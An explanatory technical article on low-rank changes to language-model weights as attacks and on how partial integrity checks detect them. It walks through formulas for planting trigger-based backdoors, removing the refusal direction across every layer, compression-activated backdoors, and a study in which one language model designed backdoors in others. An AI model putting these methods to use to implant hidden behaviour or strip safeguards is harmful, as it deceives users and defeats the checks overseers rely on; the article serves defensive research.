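# Low-rank changes to model weights as attacks, and how partial integrity checks fare against them

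## Weight matrices, rank and integrity checks

A large language model consists mostly of tables of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model. To change what the model does, it is sometimes enough to multiply one column of numbers by one row of numbers and add the result to a single table. Such an addition has rank one. A *low-rank edit* is an addition of rank one or some other small rank. Developers routinely use low-rank edits to adapt models with fewer resources than full retraining would take. Attackers can use them too, for instance to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

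An *integrity check* tests whether a model's weights are still the ones its user expects. The most thorough checks read every weight, but many practical ones read only some. Whether a partial check catches a low-rank edit depends on three easily confused properties of the edit: its rank, the number of weights it changes, and the size of those changes.

### What a weight matrix does

A *weight matrix* is a table of learned numbers (the weights) that a layer of the model multiplies with its input. The input is a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Each row of the matrix produces one number of the output: multiply every entry in the row by the matching entry of the input, then add up the products. For a matrix $W$ and an input $x$,

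$$(Wx)_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The entry $W_{ij}$ therefore sets how strongly input number $j$ counts towards output number $i$. A change to row $i$ affects only output number $i$, and a change to column $j$ has no effect on the output when input number $j$ is zero. Because multiplication distributes over addition, adding a change $\Delta$ to the matrix gives $(W+\Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x$, which is the old output plus the output of $\Delta$ alone.

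Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens' vectors, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack in terms of a running vector that the layers share, called the *residual stream*. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. At any depth, the stream is simply the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

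Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. An altered matrix in one layer can therefore affect every later layer, which is a large part of why tampering with a single matrix can be enough for an attack. Their detailed analysis covers only toy models with at most two attention layers, but the additive design is part of the architecture regardless of the number of layers.

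### Rank, support and relative size

The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others. In a rank-1 matrix, every row is a multiple of a single row. Any such matrix can be written as a column vector $u$ times a row vector $v^\top$, called an *outer product*, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. A matrix of rank $r$ can be written as a sum of $r$ outer products, but no fewer.

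The *support* of a change $\Delta$ is the set of weights it alters, which are the positions where $\Delta$ is not zero. Its *relative size* is the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the Frobenius norm of the original matrix.

Small matrices show how far apart these measures can lie. Here is a dense change $D$ to a 4 by 4 matrix:

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&1\\2&-2&2&2\\2&-2&2&2\\4&-4&4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

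It has rank one and alters all 16 entries. A row change $R$ also has rank one, but its column vector has a single non-zero number, so it alters a single row. A scattered change $S$ alters four entries, no two of them in the same row or column:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\5&-5&5&5\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&5&0\\5&0&0&0\\0&0&0&5\\0&5&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

No row of $S$ is a combination of the others, so $S$ has rank four, the highest rank possible here.

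| Change | Rank | Weights altered | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, $D$ | 1 | 16 of 16 | 10 |
| Single row, $R$ | 1 | 4 of 16 | 10 |
| Scattered, $S$ | 4 | 4 of 16 | 10 |

If the original matrix has a Frobenius norm of 200, each of these changes has a relative size of 5%. The relative size does not indicate a change's rank or support.

The pattern holds for matrices of any dimensions. A rank-1 change alters as many weights as the number of non-zero entries in $u$ times the number in $v$, which can be anything from one weight to the whole matrix. Its Frobenius norm is the length of $u$ times the length of $v$, so halving $u$ halves the size and leaves rank and support alone. A change to $k$ weights has rank at most $k$, and reaches $k$ when no two of the weights share a row or a column. (Computers store weights with limited precision. Rounding can wipe out the smallest parts of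 a dense change, and it leaves a stored difference that has rank one only approximately.)

Real rank-1 edits can change nearly every entry in a matrix or only one row or column. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues had one language model edit the weights of others. One edit added a rank-1 matrix that changed 22.47 million of a weight matrix's 22.54 million entries, with a relative size of 0.54%. Another rewrote one neuron in a different model, changing 6,144 numbers, or 0.0005% of that model's parameters. A neuron's weights fill one row or column of each matrix they belong to, so this edit also has rank 1 in each matrix.

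### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank changes came into wide use as a way of saving money. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on narrower material, ordinarily adjusts every weight and yields a complete new model for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation instead. LoRA freezes the original matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it: $B$, with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The adapted layer uses

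$$W = W_0 + BA ,$$

and the change $BA$ cannot have a rank above $r$. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact equivalent of the original.

In the largest version of GPT-3, the running vector has 12,288 numbers, and a square matrix of that width holds 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights. A full-rank change to the matrix requires setting that many numbers, while a rank-1 change requires only 12,288 + 12,288 = 24,576, roughly one for every six thousand weights. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even at this width. By using rank-4 changes on two kinds of attention matrix, they cut the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

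Anyone who has trained an adapter can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and keep only the sum. Hu and colleagues count this as an advantage because the merged model runs exactly as fast as the original. The stored matrix also keeps the same shape and size, so the change can't be detected from the file's layout. The 24,576 numbers that describe the change can alter as many as 151 million weights.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the only training signal is a reward for correct answers, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Putting a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, takes about three million parameters in total. That is ample because such training supplies little information, about 320,000 bits in one experiment by Thinking Machines'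 estimate. With large supervised datasets, low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind full fine-tuning.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 change to each of 448 matrices in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using a thousand worked solutions from a reasoning model. These changes had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. On three reasoning benchmarks, they achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

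Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method takes fixed directions from the original matrix and trains only a handful of coefficients that mix them, with many matrices sharing the same coefficients. Training thirteen numbers (26 bytes) raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. The update formula still spreads those thirteen numbers over whole matrices, so the length of a change's description is a poor guide to how many weights it alters.

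Part of this success probably comes from what the models had already learned. Morris and colleagues suspect that the original training of Qwen models included similar problems. If so, the small change mostly brings out an existing ability rather than creating a new one. This hardly reduces the risk, because a large model has many abilities that an attacker might want to bring out.

### Who can alter the weights

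The attacker with the easiest access is a *republisher*, who alters a model with public weights and offers the result to others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists arbitrary modification and irreversible spread among the difficulties specific to such models. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that somebody may have modified or repackaged a model before an organisation receives it. The article cites a demonstration by ProjectDiscovery, whose researchers used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Inside a coding tool, the altered model leaked project credentials when its trigger appeared. In another demonstration, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed about 0.02% of a model's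 parameters.

An *insider* can write to the files of the organisation that runs the model, using their own permissions or stolen ones. Unlike most republishers, an insider may also be able to change the records against which the organisation checks those files. The research organisation RAND recommends isolating the storage that holds the weights to protect against tampering as well as theft.

The third kind of attacker *disturbs memory* without touching a file. Rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. A *bit-flip attack* uses these faults to change a few stored bits of a model's weights. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended Rowhammer to NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory and reduced models' accuracy by up to 80%. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed that a user without special privileges can corrupt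 such memory even with error correction switched on.

A republisher or an insider can make any change to the weights, dense or sparse. Bit flips alter only a few weights, usually scattered ones, so the change tends to resemble $S$ in the example above, with few nonzero entries and a rank about as high as the number of altered weights. A check of the file on disk can detect changes made by a republisher or an insider, but it misses bits flipped after the model has loaded, because those flips leave the file intact.

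### Reference copies, coverage and cost

An integrity check compares a model's weights with a *reference copy*, which is either a trusted copy of the weights or a value computed from one. A complete second copy lets a defender locate every altered weight but requires storing the model twice. A digest, a short value computed from the whole file, takes only a few dozen bytes but shows only that something has changed. Publishers can sign a digest so that recipients know where it came from. Either kind of reference must be kept where the attacker cannot change it. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021), a defence against bit flips, keeps its reference values in secure memory on the processor chip, which the assumed attacker cannot disturb. A perfect match shows only that the weights are the same as the trusted copy, so if that copy already contained a backdoor, the checked model contains it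 too.

The *coverage* of a check is the share of the weights it reads, and a *partial check* has coverage below 100%. Defenders accept partial checks to save time, storage and memory traffic.

On small devices all of these are scarce. Li and colleagues simulated a modest eight-core processor running ResNet-18, an image classifier. Classifying one image took 3.268 seconds, and a standard checksum over all the weights added 0.317 seconds, almost 10%. For the smaller ResNet-20, it added 27%. The checksums for ResNet-18 also needed 36.4 kilobytes of secure storage, on a processor whose larger cache held 64 kilobytes. In response, Li and colleagues still checked every weight but stored much less data about each group of weights. Other defenders read fewer weights.

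Checking all the weights of a large model is slow because there is so much data to read. Leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines, and at two bytes each a trillion parameters fill two terabytes. A drive that delivers five gigabytes a second needs almost seven minutes to read them. That delay is tolerable after a download, so it doesn't justify skipping a full check at that point. Full checks become a serious burden when they must run repeatedly to guard against someone who can alter weights in memory at any moment. A processor generating text with a conventional model already fetches all the weights from memory for each new token, so a separate full check before every token would roughly double that traffic. An hourly check would add little traffic, but an altered model could run for up to an hour before the next check.

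How much checking fewer entries reduces the chance of detecting a change depends heavily on the change's support. Suppose a check compares one randomly chosen entry of the 4 by 4 matrix with a reference copy, so its coverage is one sixteenth. The check is certain to detect the dense change $D$ but has only a one in four chance of detecting the row change $R$, although the two changes have the same rank and size.

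## How a rank-1 change alters what a model does

Adding a rank-1 matrix $uv^\top$ to a weight matrix $W$ gives, for any input $x$,

$$(W+uv^\top)x = Wx + u\,(v\cdot x).$$

$v\cdot x$ is a single number, the sum of the products of matching entries of $v$ and $x$. It is large when the two vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point opposite ways. The layer adds $u$, multiplied by this number, to its usual output. The *read direction* $v$ therefore determines which inputs set off the change and how strongly, and the *write direction* $u$ determines what the change adds. *Steer2Edit* (2026), a method for editing the weights of individual model components, builds its edits from these two directions and a strength. It treats a rank-1 change as the minimal modification that can push a layer's output along a chosen direction.

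A rank-1 edit adds the same vector $u$ to the layer's output for every input, and only the amount varies. A single direction can still be enough to change what a language model does, because many of the model's concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in its internal vectors. *Activation steering* uses this by adding a fixed vector to a layer's output while the model runs, without changing the weight matrices. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is the same as changing the layer's bias, a vector that the layer adds to every output. A rank-1 edit amounts to steering whose strength depends on the input.

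A rank-1 change can be very selective about which inputs it affects, because long vectors can point in many directions that barely overlap. Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the maximum, which is 0.9% for vectors of 12,288 numbers. If a layer's inputs were random, a change tuned to one of them would barely affect the rest. Real inputs have much in common, so side effects need more attention than this estimate suggests.

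### The smallest change that redirects one input

Suppose that a layer should give the output $t$ for one particular input $k$, where it now gives $Wk$. The change $\Delta$ must supply the difference, so $\Delta k = t - Wk$. Many matrices meet this condition. The one with the smallest Frobenius norm is

$$\Delta^* = \frac{(t-Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

It is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. To check that it works, multiply it by $k$: the factor $k^\top k$ cancels and leaves $t-Wk$. To see that nothing smaller works, write any other solution as $\Delta^*+Q$. Both solutions send $k$ to the same place, so $Qk=0$, which means that every row of $Q$ is perpendicular to $k$. Every row of $\Delta^*$ is a multiple of $k$. The two matrices are therefore perpendicular, row by row, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

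$$\|\Delta^*+Q\|_F^2=\|\Delta^*\|_F^2+\|Q\|_F^2 .$$

Any $Q$ other than zero makes the change larger.

Take a 2 by 2 matrix, an input $k=(1,2)$ and a target $t=(9,1)$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wk=\begin{pmatrix}4\\6\end{pmatrix},\qquad t-Wk=\begin{pmatrix}5\\-5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $k^\top k=5$, the smallest change is

$$\Delta^*=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}5\\-5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

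and the edited matrix sends $(1,2)$ to $(9,1)$ as required. The input $(2,-1)$ is perpendicular to $k$, and its output does not move at all. The input $(1,1)$ overlaps heavily with $k$, and its output moves by $(3,-3)$, more than half of what $k$ itself receives.

The norm of $\Delta^*$ is the length of $t-Wk$ divided by the length of $k$, here $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. An editor could change fewer weights by putting the whole change in the second column, as $(2.5,-2.5)$. This change also has rank one and sends $k$ to $t$, but it alters two weights instead of four, and its norm is larger, at 3.54. The increase is small in this toy case, but for an input with 10,000 entries of equal magnitude, putting the change in one column would make its norm 100 times as large.

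The same formula explains why effective edits can be so small relative to the matrix. A matrix with $n$ columns stretches an input by a root-mean-square average, over all directions, of the matrix's Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt n$. Shifting the output for a typical input by as much as that output's own length therefore takes an edit with a relative size of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.9% with 12,288 columns. By this standard, the 0.54% edit that Liu and colleagues measured is unremarkable. The required size is small because the matrix contains the responses to thousands of independent directions, and the edit replaces just one of them.

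Adding context to a prompt has the same effect on an MLP matrix's output as a rank-1 change to the matrix. Let $a$ be the vector that an attention layer passes to the first MLP matrix when the model sees only a question, and $a+d$ the vector it passes when some context precedes the question. With the context, the matrix outputs $W(a+d)$ instead of $Wa$. Setting $k=a$ and $t=W(a+d)$ in the formula gives a rank-1 change, $(Wd)a^\top/(a^\top a)$, that produces the same output without the context. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that running a simplified transformer block with context is mathematically equivalent to running it without context after a minimal low-rank update to its MLP weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result, pairing the rank-1 update of the first MLP matrix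 with an adjustment to the last layer's biases. A single rank-1 change can therefore have as rich an effect as a prompt at a given layer and token. But the update depends on $a$ and so differs from one token to the next, which means the equivalence does not show that one stored edit can replace a prompt.

### Limiting side effects

The minimum-norm formula treats all input directions alike, although a model uses some far more than others. A small change along a heavily used direction can do more damage than a larger change along a rarely used one.

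*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) aimed to change one rule of a trained image generator "with minimal collateral damage". It treated a single layer as an *associative memory*, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors, called keys and values, and returns roughly the right value when it multiplies a key.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. An MLP layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the nonlinear function produce the layer's neuron activations, which serve as the key. The second matrix turns that key into a value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME edits the second matrix so that the key for a subject, such as the Space Needle, produces a value that leads the model to a new fact, such as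 that the Space Needle is in Paris.

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that arise in ordinary text, and let $C=KK^\top$. Up to scale, $C$ is the (uncentred) covariance of those keys: it records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. They assumed that the original matrix already fits its stored pairs as well as possible in the least-squares sense. Any change $\Delta$ then adds exactly $\|\Delta K\|_F^2$ to the squared error, which is the total disturbance to the layer's outputs on ordinary keys. ROME minimises that disturbance, subject to sending $k$ exactly to $t$. The solution is

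$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}}=\frac{(t-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

This is the minimum-norm formula in rescaled coordinates, since the disturbance equals the squared norm of $\Delta C^{1/2}$. The write direction is unchanged, but the read direction is now $C^{-1}k$ instead of $k$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the components of $k$ that ordinary text uses heavily and enlarges those it seldom uses, so the edit identifies its subject by what is unusual about it. If ordinary keys were spread equally over all directions, $C$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the two formulas would agree.

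Suppose that the 2 by 2 example has two ordinary inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Then $C$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the weighted change comes out as

$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.25\\-2.5&-1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

All three changes in the table have rank one and send $(1,2)$ to $(9,1)$.

| Change | Weights altered | Frobenius norm | Shift for $(1,0)$ | Shift for $(0,2)$ | Total squared disturbance |
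|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 4 | 3.16 | $(1,-1)$ | $(4,-4)$ | 34 |
| Second column only | 2 | 3.54 | $(0,0)$ | $(5,-5)$ | 50 |
| Weighted by covariance | 4 | 3.95 | $(2.5,-2.5)$ | $(2.5,-2.5)$ | 25 |

The weighted change disturbs ordinary inputs least but has the largest norm, so a defender who measures the size of the change will find it slightly easier to detect than a cruder one. The weighting also doesn't guarantee a smaller disturbance for every input. For example, the output for $(1,0)$ moves further under the weighted change than under the minimum-norm change.

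Later methods apply the same algebra to many facts at once. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares their formulas and shows that the rank of a batch update generally equals the number of edited facts. The paper uses that structure to recover the edited subjects from the weights, as a later section explains. One of the methods, AlphaEdit, goes further than weighting $k$ and keeps only the part of it that is perpendicular to all the keys to be preserved. In the idealised algebra, the update then leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged.

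### Rewriting one neuron

The read direction $C^{-1}k$ usually has no zero entries, so ROME changes nearly every entry of the matrix. Rewriting a single neuron is also a rank-1 change, but it affects only one row or column.

A neuron in an MLP layer owns one row of the first matrix, $a^\top$, and one column of the second, $b$. It contributes $b\,\sigma(a\cdot x)$ to the layer's output, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ and $b$ with $b'$ changes the two matrices by

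$$\Delta_{\text{first}}=\mathbf 1_i\,(a'-a)^\top,\qquad \Delta_{\text{second}}=(b'-b)\,\mathbf 1_i^\top ,$$

where $\mathbf 1_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the neuron's position and zeros everywhere else. Each change is an outer product, and $\mathbf 1_i$ confines it to one row or one column. In the largest GPT-3, whose MLP layers have 49,152 neurons, such an edit alters one weight in every 49,152 in the two matrices. (Many newer models split the first matrix in two, so a neuron has two rows and a column.)

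Together, the two small changes can have almost no effect until the overlap $v\cdot x$ crosses a threshold, which a rank-1 change to one matrix can't do. The term $u(v\cdot x)$ grows in proportion to the overlap, so a weak overlap still has a weak effect. A neuron's response passes through $\sigma$ first, and common choices of $\sigma$ output zero or nearly zero for negative numbers, so a suitable bias keeps the neuron's contribution near zero below the threshold. This behavior is close to the definition of a backdoor, and producing it requires changing a few thousand weights.

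Writing a change through a single neuron erases that neuron's old function. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares this method with a ROME-style rank-one update, which spreads over the whole layer and needs no spare neuron. When a spare neuron was available, using it to raise a chosen word into the model's ten most likely predictions increased the loss on other text by only 0.0016 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with 0.0681 for a simplified rank-one update.

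### Removing a direction

An edit can also take something away. Let $r$ be a direction of length one in a layer's output. The matrix

$$W' = W - r\,r^\top W$$

gives the same output as $W$ with the component along $r$ deleted. Multiplying by $r^\top$ confirms it: $r^\top W' = r^\top W-(r^\top r)\,r^\top W=0$, so no input can make the layer write anything along $r$. The change is the column vector $-r$ times the row vector $r^\top W$, and has rank one. Its write direction is $-r$ and its read direction is $W^\top r$, which measures how much the original layer would have written along $r$ for a given input. The edit subtracts precisely that amount.

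With the same $W$ as before and $r=(0.6,0.8)$, the row vector $r^\top W$ is $(1.2,\,3)$ and

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.72&1.8\\0.96&2.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.28&-0.8\\-0.96&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,2)$ used to give $(4,6)$ and now gives $(-0.32,\,0.24)$, which is $(4,6) - 7.2\,r$. Every entry of the matrix has changed. In a large matrix, the change would be small relative to the whole, because an average direction accounts for only $1/d$ of the squared norm of a matrix with $d$ rows.

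Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this formula to a direction $r$ in the residual stream that chat models depend on to refuse harmful requests. They edited every matrix that writes to the stream, because any matrix left unedited could put the component along $r$ back. These matrices are the embedding matrix that supplies each token's starting vector, the positional embeddings where a model has them, and the output matrix of every attention and MLP layer. The team also edited the output biases in the same way.

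The result is equivalent to deleting the component along $r$ from the stream after every layer while the model runs. The argument goes layer by layer. The edited embedding starts the stream with nothing along $r$. If the stream $x$ has nothing along $r$ when it reaches a layer, then deleting the component after the layer has added $Wy$ gives

$$(x+Wy)-r\,r^\top(x+Wy)=x+(W-r\,r^\top W)\,y,$$

which is what the edited matrix produces on its own. The next layer again receives a stream with nothing along $r$, and so on to the end. No approximation enters, and the nonlinear functions inside the layers make no difference.

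Rank describes each matrix separately, so an edit that is rank-1 in every matrix it changes can still change many matrices. In a model with 80 layers, such as Llama-3 70B, an edit could change 160 attention and MLP output matrices as well as the embedding, whereas ROME changes one matrix. A defender who inspects only a few layers is much more likely to find the first kind of edit.

### How large a change has to be

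The minimum-norm formula takes the layer's target output $t$ as given. An attacker or a developer usually has a final output in mind, many layers later. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, close this gap for a single edited layer. They assume that the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that one can work back from a slightly different final output to the layer output that would cause it. Let $R$ hold the layer's inputs for a set of samples, one per column, and let $M$ hold the differences between the layer outputs that the new final outputs require and the present ones. The smallest change is then

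$$\Delta W^*=M R^{\dagger},$$

where $R^\dagger$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that have none. For a single sample, $R$ is just $k$, its pseudoinverse is $k^\top/(k^\top k)$, and the formula reduces to $\Delta^*$.

In the general version, a sample whose output should stay the same contributes a column of zeros to $M$. The rank of the change therefore can't exceed the number of samples whose output should differ, however many others the edit has to preserve. For example, a rank-1 change can alter one answer while keeping a thousand others fixed, provided that the altered sample's input to the layer is not a linear combination of the preserved samples' inputs.

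The required size depends on both sides of the edited layer. The layers after it determine how far the layer's output must travel before the final answer changes, which is the size of $M$. The layers before it determine how distinct the inputs are. When $R$ has very small singular values, because some inputs nearly coincide or nearly depend on each other, $R^\dagger$ can be very large. The 2 by 2 example shows the effect. Redirecting $(1,2)$ takes a change of norm 3.16, but doing so while keeping the output for $(1,1)$ fixed takes

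$$\begin{pmatrix}-5&5\\5&-5\end{pmatrix},$$

which has norm 10. The two inputs point in similar directions, and separating similar inputs is expensive. A backdoor whose trigger produces an unusual internal vector needs a smaller change than one whose trigger resembles ordinary text.

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. For one point, they computed the smallest change to each layer that would flip its class, and obtained norms of 0.421, 0.198, 0.151, 0.104 and 0.105. They then trained each layer separately to flip the class, using three strengths of penalty on the size of the change. In all fifteen runs, the class flipped when the trained change was larger than the computed minimum and stayed the same when it was smaller. With the middle penalty, training found flips in layers 4 and 5 at 0.110 and 0.112, barely above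 the minimum. The theorem concerns only one exact target output, and a smaller change might reach some other output in the wrong class, so this agreement is somewhat better than the theorem guarantees.

Allowing an edit to change more layers can never raise its minimum total size, since the editor can leave the extra layers alone. In a ten-layer network, Evans and Tanner found that the total fell as they allowed changes in more layers. Spreading an edit across layers can thus reduce its total size but changes more weights, just as filling a whole matrix did compared with filling one column.

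For edits to several layers at once, Evans and Tanner have no exact formula, but they prove a lower bound on the norm of a change that can flip the model's answer. The bound is $\gamma/(\sqrt2\,L)$, where the *margin* $\gamma$ is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the runner-up's, and $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its weights into a change in its scores. The bound is loose. For one image and a ResNet18 classifier with a hidden backdoor, the bound was 0.0032, using an estimated $L$. When they pruned the network by setting its smallest weights to zero, the answer flipped only when the change reached 0.0914, nearly thirty times the bound.

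### Backdoors that compression activates

Evans and Tanner apply their results to an attack that the victim completes by compressing the model, as users often do before running one. *Low-rank compression* writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, keeps the $k$ pieces with the largest size $\sigma_i$, and discards the rest. The read directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions $u_i$. A publisher can train a model that behaves well in full but misbehaves once the smaller pieces are removed.

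For the final layer, the condition for this is explicit. Let $z$ be the layer's input, $\delta$ the vector that subtracts the runner-up's score from the correct one, and $m_0$ the margin before compression. Discarding the pieces after the $k$th lowers the margin by

$$s_k=\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i\,(\delta\cdot u_i)\,(v_i\cdot z),$$

and the answer flips when $s_k>m_0$. Each term is a familiar read and write: a discarded piece matters only if the input overlaps its read direction and its write direction favours one class over the other. If the input has no overlap with any discarded read direction, compression can't change the answer, whatever the size of the pieces.

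CIFAR-10 images fall into ten classes, so the final layer of a classifier trained on them has at most ten such pieces. Evans and Tanner trained a VGG16 classifier with a dormant backdoor, whose trigger produced the attacker's answer 10.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Compressing the final layer by discarding its two smallest pieces, a rank-2 change, raised that rate to 96.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.9% to 85.1%. The publisher's reference copy would contain the same dormant backdoor.

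The difference before and after compression was less clear-cut in Phi-2, a small language model. Its trigger already worked 45.5% of the time before compression, and 86.0% after Evans and Tanner cut the final layer from rank 2,560 to 1,500.

### Where the linear account stops

The expression $u(v\cdot x)$ gives the exact change to the output of the edited matrix. That change then passes through normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, attention, and the nonlinear functions of later MLP layers. Doubling $u$ doubles the change at the matrix's output, but it may have no further effect on the model's answer, or it may make the model produce nonsense.

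ROME's formula guarantees that the layer outputs $t$ for the key $k$, but algebra alone isn't enough to find the $t$ that will make a model answer "Paris". Meng and colleagues found that vector by numerical optimisation through the rest of the network. Inputs pose a similar problem, because the earlier layers compute $x$ from the text. Someone who discovers a suspicious read direction in a matrix has to run the model to find out which sentences produce an $x$ that overlaps with it.

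Edits to several layers also interfere with each other. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which extended ROME to large batches of facts, spreads its changes over a range of MLP layers. Each change shifts the inputs to the layers above it, so the method has to remeasure the activations after each one.

The theory of minimal perturbations has the same problem, because it assumes that later layers are locally invertible. ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, loses information and can be inverted only where its inputs are positive. Pooling layers, which replace a group of numbers with their average or maximum, are not invertible at all. For these layers, using a substitute for the inverse still yields a change that has the intended effect, though it may not be the smallest one.

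Language models do not meet the assumption either, so Evans and Tanner replace the later layers with their best linear approximation around the current input. This works for changes small enough to leave roughly the same neurons active. For Phi-2, the approximation suggested that compressing to about rank 1,900 would not change the outputs on the validation samples, while the more cautious lower bound put the limit near 2,100. Evans and Tanner describe the estimate as a tool for analysing sensitivity, not a certificate, and their other results support this. The single-layer formula does not cover simultaneous changes. When they compressed the second MLP matrix in all 32 blocks of a backdoored Phi-2 to rank 2,000, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time, but accuracy on clean questions dropped from 87.5% to 55.0%.

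## What low-rank edits have been shown to do

In 2023, the company Mithril Security used rank-one editing to make an open language model, GPT-J-6B, state a chosen falsehood. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an early warning about models from public sites. Researchers have since used small edits to plant backdoors that respond to one exact string, to make an AI agent issue a fixed command, to stop models refusing harmful requests, and to cause bad behaviour on topics far from the training data.

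### Backdoors that a language model designed

Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model, a copy of a smaller model, about 770 labelled reviews and a plain-English description of a backdoor. DeepSeek Flash could inspect the weights, run the smaller model within a budget and do linear algebra. It could not train the model, and nobody told it which layer to change or what formula to use. The experiment covered three target models (Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B) and two kinds of review (IMDb films and Yelp businesses), with three sessions per pairing, 18 in all.

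The target models were asked to label reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make them label positive reviews "Negative" when the prompt ended with a single section sign (§), and to leave their other answers unchanged. To test whether only this trigger worked, Liu and colleagues ran every review in five control versions: one without the sign, one with the sign inside the review, and three with near misses such as a doubled sign. They ended each session before testing and loaded only the edited weights, so any change in behaviour had to come from those weights.

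After the edits, the trigger flipped an average of 99.2% of positive reviews in the domain that DeepSeek Flash had worked with and 97.6% in the other, compared with at most 5.1% before. Accuracy on clean reviews changed by 0.3 percentage points, and average scores on tests of general ability stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average.

Making the edits selective was harder than making them effective. The first edits flipped 67% to 90% of the positive reviews, but they also raised errors on the near misses by 25 to 55 points. DeepSeek Flash needed several revisions to reduce that increase to about 4 points. Even then, selectivity depended on the dataset. When Liu and colleagues tried edits designed on Yelp's short, uniform reviews on IMdb, errors on near misses rose by 9 to 11 points, while edits designed on IMDb raised them by at most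 5 points on Yelp.

In 17 of the 18 sessions, DeepSeek Flash made a low-rank change to a whole MLP output matrix. One of these was the dense rank-1 edit to SmolLM3-3B described earlier, which had a relative size of 0.54% and flipped every positive review in both domains. Some of the other dense edits were smaller, down to 0.29%.

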